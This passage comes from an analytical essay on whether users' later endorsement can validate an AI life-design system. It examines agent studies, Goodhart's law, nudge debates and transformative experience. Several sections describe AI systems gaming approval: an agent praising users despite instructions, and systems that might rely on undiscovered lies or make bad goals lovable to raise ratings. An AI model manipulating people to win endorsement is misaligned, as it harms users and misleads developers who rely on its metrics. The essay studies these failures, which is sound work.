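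In the questionnaires at the end of the study, however, people who had talked to the agent had a weaker sense of meaning and purpose than those who had used the form (a standardized effect of −0.08). They also identified less with their career commitments (−0.07) and had more doubts about their careers (0.04). These effects are small, and being less settled isn't always bad for someone in her twenties. The agent's users were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of them. The daily surveys suggested that both versions of the programme worked, so the agent's users may have ended up better off than they started, but by less than if they had used the form.

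Again, no participant could have noticed this from their own experience, because each used either the agent or the form. Of the agent's users, 91% found the activities at least somewhat engaging. About two thirds said afterwards that the study hadn't changed how they thought about themselves, and some wrote that it had confirmed what they already believed.

The transcripts suggest one reason for the added doubt. The agent's instructions required participants to settle on a goal, an obstacle and so on. In 175 cases, someone answered a request for a decision by combining the options or saying they didn't know, and the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these people then made a choice, but they stated it less firmly than people who had decided without being pressed. Participants who received more requests to decide had more doubts at the end of the study, even after the researchers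 adjusted for initial doubt.

That link might not be causal, because indecisive people would have drawn more requests from the agent and might have ended up more doubtful anyway. It was also the only one of 32 associations to survive statistical correction, in a sample of 107 people. But it fits with how people often say yes to end an awkward conversation and then don't feel bound by their answer. The form accepted vague answers without further requests.

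But praise had no detectable effect. The agent praised participants in about half of its messages, despite instructions not to be overly agreeable, and those who got the most praise did no worse than those who got the least. Nepal and colleagues note that they could not compare heavy praise with none, because every participant got some.

### What later reflection catches and misses

Reflection seems to work best against influence when the results conflict with what a person still believes and wants. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages could see the damage, and they still had their own sense of how they talk to the people they love. Shoppers who bought the wrong television knew what they had needed. Commitments made under pressure may weaken once the pressure stops, so asking people whether they endorse a goal a few weeks later is better than asking at the end of the session.

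Reflection works much less well when a person has no sign from her own experience that something went wrong. She may hold a false belief she never has reason to test, or remember the system's reason as her own. She may be grateful for help that did her no more good than talking about her hobbies would have. Thinking more carefully won't reliably correct these mistakes, because she would still be relying on false or incomplete information. An outsider can often correct them by giving her the facts, showing her the original record or comparing her with people who used a different system.

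Changes in a person's standards may be the most serious case, and the one with the least evidence here. The choice-blindness experiments changed people's opinions on particular political questions for at least a week, but did not change what they wanted from life. The belief that people will approve of how a system has reshaped their values therefore rests mostly on argument, and on what we know of people who adapt to deprivation without any AI involved. Critics of endorsement have a plausible case on this point, but they have not demonstrated it.

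Reflective endorsement is only a partial safeguard against manipulation. Training a system on considered judgements that users make months later will probably discourage clumsy pressure and lies that they are bound to discover. It will do little to discourage lies that users never discover, and the system may come to rely on those instead.

### A longer test

The follow-up periods in these studies ranged from a week to a month. To find out whether people eventually notice influence on their goals, researchers would have to influence those goals in known ways and follow up much later.

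Researchers could recruit people who want to take up a hobby and who agree beforehand that an app may try to influence them without saying how. The app would give everyone ordinary help with their hobby, and the researchers would randomly assign each person to one of five groups. The first group would get only that help. The app would also flatter the second group and give the third a false but harmless piece of information, such as an exaggerated claim about how quickly most beginners improve. It would give the fourth group a false account of why they had chosen their hobby. With the fifth, it would consistently praise winning over enjoyment, so the researchers could see whether people came to judge their hobby by different standards.

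After one month, six months and two years, interviewers would ask people whether they were glad they had taken up the hobby, and whether and how they thought the app had influenced them. The study needs the group that got only ordinary help because some people will suspect an app whatever it does. Suppose 40% of the people the app flattered say that it flattered them, but so do 35% of those who got only ordinary help. Flattery would then have raised the figure by only five percentage points, and most of the apparent detection would be general suspicion.

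Asking people about influence might itself make them suspicious, so the interviewers should ask a random half of each group about it only at the end of the two years. After the final interview, they would explain what the app had done and ask again whether people endorsed their hobby. If approval then fell sharply, a five-minute explanation would have revealed something that two years of living with the hobby had not. If detection had risen steadily over the two years and the explanation changed few minds, defenders would have good grounds for trusting late verdicts. With about 400 people in each group at the last interview, the study could reliably detect differences of ten percentage points, but many people would drop out, so the researchers would have to start with considerably more.

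The results would be hardest to interpret for the group that the app had taught to care about winning. The researchers would need to record what these people valued at the start, because the participants might not remember. Suppose they end up caring much more about winning than the other groups do, and still say, after hearing the full explanation, that they are glad of it. The study would then have shown that the app changed their values and that reflection did not undo the change, but it could not show whether the change was bad for them.

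## What endorsement still shows when it has been optimized for

When a user of a system that already aims at endorsement says she is glad of her goal, the developer can treat this as evidence that the goal was good for her only if people are more likely to approve of good goals than bad ones.

Suppose a system proposes 200 goals, of which 100 are good for the people who take them up and 100 are bad. Before any optimization, people endorse 80% of the good goals and 20% of the bad ones, so an endorsed goal has an 80% chance of being good. Suppose training then raises the two rates to 97% and 90%. People now endorse 97 good goals and 90 bad ones, so the chance that an endorsed goal is good falls to 97 in 187, or 52%, which is only slightly above the 50% chance for a goal picked at random.

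Bayes's rule gives the general relation:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{endorsed})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{endorsed})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{endorsed} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{endorsed} \mid \text{bad})}$$

The last fraction is the strength of the evidence. In this example, training reduces it from 4 to 1.08 while raising the share of all goals that people endorse from 50% to 93.5%. The company's measure would therefore improve while losing nearly all its value as evidence.

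Users could still be better off. If training also taught the system to propose better goals, so that 70% of them were good, an endorsed goal would have a 72% chance of being good. Defenders of endorsement can fairly point to that improvement, but we would have to learn about it in some other way, because a user's endorsement raises the chance that a goal is good by only two percentage points.

Asking more people helps a developer only if she knows the new rates at which people endorse good and bad goals. Suppose 200 people try a goal that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. About 194 will endorse it if it is good and about 180 if it is bad, and chance rarely produces a gap that wide. But if she still relied on the old rates, she would see 180 endorsements and feel sure that the bad goal was good. To learn the new rates, she would need an independent way to tell good goals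 from bad ones.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Approval can lose some of its value as evidence even if the system never influences anyone. Suppose a company builds 100 versions of a life-design system, and each version's approval score $A$ is the true value $V$ of the goals it proposes plus an error $E$ that has nothing to do with that value. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0. The best estimate of a version's true value is then a fixed share of its score:

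$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid A] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2} \, A$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of value and error. If both are 1, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 3.55 on average. Half of that, about 1.77, is true value and the rest is error. A company that could observe true value directly would find a version with a true value of about 2.5.

If the error has nine times the variance of the true value, the top score more than doubles, to about 7.9, but the winner's true value falls by more than half, to about 0.79. The company still does better than it would by picking a version at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that harder selection can raise true value indefinitely if the error is independent of the true value, large errors are rare enough, and true value has no upper limit.

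Approval is much less useful for comparing the versions that score highest on it. If true value and the error in approval have equal variances, the correlation between approval and true value is 0.71 across all versions but only about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest approval. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this pattern benign because true value keeps rising even as the measure becomes a poorer guide to it.

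How far selection can safely go depends on how often scores contain very large errors. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a common procedure in which a program generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, assuming that true value has an upper limit. If errors are normally distributed, the chosen answer keeps getting better as the program generates more answers, because an extreme score usually reflects some real quality and not error alone. If very large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, quality levels off. If they are much more common, the chosen answer is eventually no better than average, because one huge error becomes the most likely explanation for an extreme score.

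*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough idea of how little selection that last case allows. If a measure's correlation with the true goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which is far higher than any survey of how people feel about their lives achieves.

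Such reversals seem uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a scoring model, with 32 candidate answers to each question. They found few cases in which choosing among more answers made the result worse, all in coding tasks. A computer could check the answers to the tasks they studied, so we can't assume the same holds for ratings of life goals.

A company also can't infer from a small search that a larger one would be safe. Suppose approval is misleading only for the 1% of goals with the highest scores. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 5 goals will choose one of those misleading goals about 5% of the time, but one that picks the highest-scoring of 64 will do so nearly half the time.

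### When the system can steer the error

The company's position is worse if errors are larger for bad goals than for good ones. This could easily happen with life goals, since people's opinions of a sensible evening class may vary little, while a compulsive game disgusts some players and captivates others. Suppose good goals have a true value of +1 and bad ones −1, and the errors in people's approval have a standard deviation of 1 for good goals and 3 for bad ones. If both kinds are equally common, approval can be evidence for or against a goal, depending on how high it is.

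| Approval score | Share of good goals that reach it | Share of bad goals that reach it | Chance that a goal above it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 84% | 37% | 69% |
| Above 2 | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| Above 4 | 0.1% | 5% | 3% |

Approval is a good sign here if it is mild, but a warning if it is ecstatic. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that when errors are normally distributed and largest for the worst options, enough selection leads to a worse choice than picking at random.

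A life-design system can go further, because it can influence how people feel about particular goals. Someone with a good goal will probably approve of it anyway, so a system that wants higher ratings gains most by encouraging people whose goals are going badly. The error in their approval will then tend to be high where the true value is low. Let $c$ be the covariance between value and error, which is negative in this case. The share of an approval score that reflects true value becomes

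$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2 + 2c}$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi derive this share for strong selection when value varies more than error, in which case the share is always positive. It can become negative if encouragement makes the error vary more than the value. For example, take $\sigma_V^2 = 1$, $\sigma_E^2 = 4$ and $c = -1.5$. The approval scores have the same spread as in the first example, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the scores. The best of 100 versions again scores about 3.55, but its true value is about −0.89 instead of +1.77.

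With these numbers, the system encourages people so much that bad goals become more popular than good ones. If it made them only equally popular, approval wouldn't help tell them apart. Approval is evidence against a goal only if bad goals are easier to make people love, and some probably are. For example, a system can make a puzzle league more enjoyable by arranging easy wins, but it can't make woodworking easier in the same way, because a badly cut joint won't hold a chair together.

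El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommender whose suggestions change the user's preferences, and find that optimizing the measure can become harmful even in this simple case. They conclude that tests on fixed data are inadequate for such systems, because records of past behaviour don't change in response to the system's suggestions. A company might therefore find that approval predicted well-being among last year's users, train on approval, and then discover that the relation no longer holds.

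### Approving of either life

This arithmetic assumes that a goal is good or bad for Ana regardless of what she comes to think of it. Her own case is harder because, according to the ratings in her table, she would still prefer furniture after a year of making it, and the league after a year of playing in it. If she would approve of whichever year she had, her approval can't show which was better.

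Economists have argued over a similar problem in Thaler and Sunstein's criterion that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". The dispute began when Sugden's *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) accused them of switching between two meanings of the phrase. Sometimes it means what a person would choose with complete information, full attention and perfect self-control, and sometimes it means a judgement she actually holds but fails to act on. When Thaler removed a bowl of cashews before dinner, his guests thanked him, which suggests they had wanted to stop eating.

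Many nudges are not supported by the person's own judgement. Sugden imagines a man who eats a fatty diet for years and sincerely believes that he is eating sensibly. Experts may be right that he should change, but that is their judgement and not his. Asking what he would choose if he made no mistakes doesn't settle the matter either, because even a customer who reasons perfectly might choose differently when a cafeteria rearranges its food.

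In his reply, Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguished three kinds of case:

- *People already know what they want.* Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so he is glad when his doctor sends reminders.
- *People lack self-control and know it.* Ted wants to give up smoking, and graphic pictures on cigarette packets finally get him to stop.
- *People have no settled preference, or the nudge changes it.* A default rule puts a woman in a cheap "Bronze" health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. In a parallel world, the default is a more expensive "Gold" plan with better cover, and she prefers that.

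Sunstein thinks the criterion works well for Luke and Ted. He concedes that it can't choose between the health plans, since the woman will be content with either. Someone would have to investigate which plan is better for her welfare, or look at what informed people choose when they have no default. But he argues that the criterion still excludes some options. For example, putting salads at the front of a cafeteria passes if a customer comes to like them and fails if she dislikes them.

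Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, objected that the judgements people form after a nudge may not last. He used Sunstein's example of Thomas, whose doctor persuades him to have an operation by stressing what he could lose without it. Shortly before surgery, Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. Because his judgement depends on how the options are presented, it can't determine how they ought to be presented.

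If Ana's love of the league fades when she reads a frank account of the furniture course, her preference depends on context, as Sugden expects, and an interviewer could find this out by changing the context. If it survives, she is more like the woman with the health plan. This is a bigger problem for anyone relying on her verdict, because even a stable and well-informed preference would then show only which year she happened to have.

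One response is to leave the question open. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) defends a method that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed. The method discards choices that are clearly mistakes, then ranks one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. If people's choices between the options vary with context, the method does not rank them.

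For Ana, this method ranks furniture above doing nothing, because she prefers it both before and after the league changes her. It doesn't rank furniture against the league. A critic could argue that we should discard her later preference as a mistake, since the early wins gave her a false idea of her talent. Furniture would then rank above the league. The ranking therefore depends on what we count as a mistake, which we can't determine from her endorsement.

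### Experiences that change the judge

The problem is unavoidable in choices about transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines these as experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way and also change her deeply, for instance by changing her main preferences. Having a first child is the standard example. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that the criterion gives no single answer in such cases, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. Paul and Sunstein suggest that comparing welfare directly might settle the matter, although it may be hard to measure such different lives on one scale.

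In a 2014 talk, *The Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul illustrates the difficulty by imagining that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they say it is wonderful. Their praise is weaker evidence than it seems, because you would hear it both if being a vampire were wonderful and if becoming one simply made people love being vampires.

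Testimony is sometimes stronger evidence than this. The encyclopedia describes a reply by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, who imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a positive experience they can't describe. It seems reasonable to take their word for it and look. Unlike the bite, the box doesn't change people's standards, so they judge the experience by the values they had before. A life-design company that wanted to use its customers' testimony would need to know whether pursuing its goals changed the standards customers used to judge them.

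Former members of the league would give better evidence than current ones, since they have lived both ways and have partly lost the tastes that membership gave them. If most of them look back on it fondly after taking up something else, Ana has a good reason to try it. Vampires can't provide such evidence because none of them can go back. Some goals that a system might propose, such as having a child, are also irreversible, so this evidence isn't available for them either.

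Another approach is to accept that Ana's selves disagree and weigh their verdicts. The encyclopedia describes philosopher Richard Pettigrew's method of combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, much as a society might combine its citizens' preferences. Suppose present Ana's verdict gets weight $w$ and her future self's gets $1 - w$. Furniture scores 36 whatever the weights, because it doesn't change her tastes. The league scores $-36w + 60(1 - w)$, so it wins whenever present Ana has less than a quarter of the weight.

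Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and that we may be unable to compare their satisfactions. Even if Pettigrew can answer her, we still need a way to choose the weights. Present Ana would presumably favour a high $w$, while the future Ana who loves the league would favour a low one.

### Goodhart's law without true values

If there is no fact about which year is better for Ana, it is unclear what her endorsement fails to track. Goodhart's law seems to require something the measure was meant to track. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay of his sequence *Reducing Goodhart*, the AI researcher Charlie Steiner argues that the law still applies.

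Steiner argues that a person has no single set of True Values for an AI system to learn. People are physical systems, and someone who knew the exact state of a person's brain could still describe what that person wants in several reasonable ways, with nothing to make one description the true one. He therefore rejects the usual view, which he calls Absolute Goodhart, that a person has one set of True Values and the system has an estimate of them. On that view, even a very good estimate will be slightly wrong, and a powerful system will push the world into conditions where the error matters.

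He proposes comparing the descriptions with each other, an approach he calls Relative Goodhart. Descriptions of what Ana values might come from her ratings in December, her ratings in January, how she spends free evenings, or what she tells her sister. These mostly agree in ordinary life, but they may diverge when a system strongly optimizes for the December ratings. Goodhart's law is a name for that divergence. An investigator can observe the divergence, which is an advantage over appealing to True Values that nobody can inspect.

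On this view, a system can behave badly without being wrong about what people really want. Steiner lists three ways: the system might interpret people in ways they object to, resolve conflicts among their values in a way they dislike, or push the world into conditions where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. If Ana has asked the system not to judge her by how she feels just after a win, and it does so anyway, she has a complaint whether or not there is a fact about what she really wants.

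In the comments on the essay, Steiner wrote that he would not trust his own evaluations in very strange situations, especially ones selected to produce strange evaluations, and that he would expect a trustworthy AI to avoid them. A reader answered that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past. This is a serious difficulty for life-design systems, since people often want one because they want to try something new. Steiner's caution makes sense for extreme cases but gives little guidance on ordinary new activities, such as whether to suggest that a retired engineer join a choir.

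People's standards for how their own values should change may be a better guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune. He thinks wealth may destroy his ideals, and tells his wife that if he loses them, she should regard him as no longer existing. He might later be a contented landowner, but he has said in advance that this contentment should not count. The encyclopedia also describes experiments in which people saw unwanted changes as more drastic than welcome ones, apparently because they expected their future selves to improve.

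Ana could record such standards, including any objection to arranged wins, before the system proposes anything. Her December approval would meet her own earlier standard for trusting it if she came to love the league through friends, but not if the wins were rigged, however sincere her approval was. We can say this without deciding which year was better for her.

These standards are fallible too. The young Russian may be a fanatic who would be right to change his mind, and a system that can change what Ana values may also change her opinion about how values ought to change. Steiner accepts that his approach is circular, as the idealized selves were, since people's preferences help to determine how a system should interpret their preferences. But the circularity does less damage when the system must satisfy several descriptions of a person at once. In Steiner's example, trainers reward dolphins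 for each piece of rubbish they bring, and the dolphins learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. Trainers can prevent this by inspecting the whole pool before giving a reward. This takes more work, but a dolphin would find it easier to clean the pool than to fool the trainers. Similarly, it would be harder for a system to satisfy Ana's January standards, her sister and a former league member than to raise one rating.

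### Why regret outlasts approval

Optimizing for endorsement weakens rejections as evidence much less than it weakens approvals. In the opening example, people rejected 20 of the 100 good goals and 80 of the bad ones before training, and 3 good goals and 10 bad ones after it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an endorsed goal is good | 80% | 52% |
| Chance that a rejected goal is good | 20% | 23% |
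| Share of bad goals that people reject | 80% | 10% |

Training the system to win endorsement left approval with almost no value as evidence, but rejection remained nearly as informative as before. Similarly, a job candidate chooses references who will praise her, so an employer learns little from their praise but a great deal from a warning. Someone who regrets a goal after a year of expert encouragement does so despite the system's efforts to win their approval.

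Sunstein's cafeteria fits this pattern. That the customer likes the salad can't show that the new layout was best, since she might have been just as happy with the old one, but if she disliked the salad, that would count against the new layout. Similarly, if Ana regretted the league in December, after the system had tried as hard as it could to make her love it, there would be a strong case against the league by both her earlier and her later standards.

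The last row of the table shows that rejections exposed 80% of the bad goals before training but only 10% afterwards. Hearing few regrets is therefore almost no evidence that a company's goals are good, but the company should take the regrets it does hear seriously.

Rejection can also become misleading. Suppose the system promotes only the bad goals, and does it so effectively that people endorse 97% of the good goals and 99% of the bad. If there are equal numbers of each, people reject three good goals for every bad one, so a rejected goal has a 75% chance of being good. This is an extreme case, but regret is a reliable sign of a bad goal only while the system is less successful at winning people over to bad goals than to good ones. Training for fewer regrets would put that condition at risk, which is one more reason to keep held-out checks away from the engineers.

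Sugden's point about context also applies to regret. Thomas may wish he had refused the operation only because he has just read an alarming website, and he may be glad of it again after he next speaks to his doctor. A rival company could make Ana regret the league by praising its own product enough. An interviewer could guard against this by asking her again a few weeks later, after she has heard a case for each option. If she still regrets the league then, her regret is much stronger evidence than if it depended on the last thing she read.

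When a person refuses also matters. If Ana turns down the league before trying it, the system has not yet changed her, but she may be rejecting something she knows little about. Many people would have refused opera or the violin before trying them. If she regrets joining after a year, her regret is better informed, and she feels it despite the system's influence. An early refusal is a good reason not to push her, while later regret is evidence about the goal itself and should affect what the system suggests to people like her.

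People's efforts to limit a system's influence may reveal more than their survey answers. When Sunstein asked about 200 people whether they had any problem with self-control, 70% agreed that they did. Sugden thought the question set too low a standard and proposed looking at how many people use tools to restrain themselves. He gave the example of a betting company's "panic button", which lets gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. The company had 2.7 million online users, and gamblers used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week.

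A life-design app could offer a similar button that stopped all its encouragement for three months but left the user's goal in place. Someone who pressed it would be rejecting the influence but might still want the goal. If Ana pressed it and kept playing happily, her approval would mean more than it did while the app was praising her, although the app might already have changed her tastes permanently. If she quit playing within a fortnight, she would learn something about the league that a year of high ratings had not revealed. A user's choice never to press the button would be harder to interpret, since some users would value the encouragement and others would have come to depend on it.
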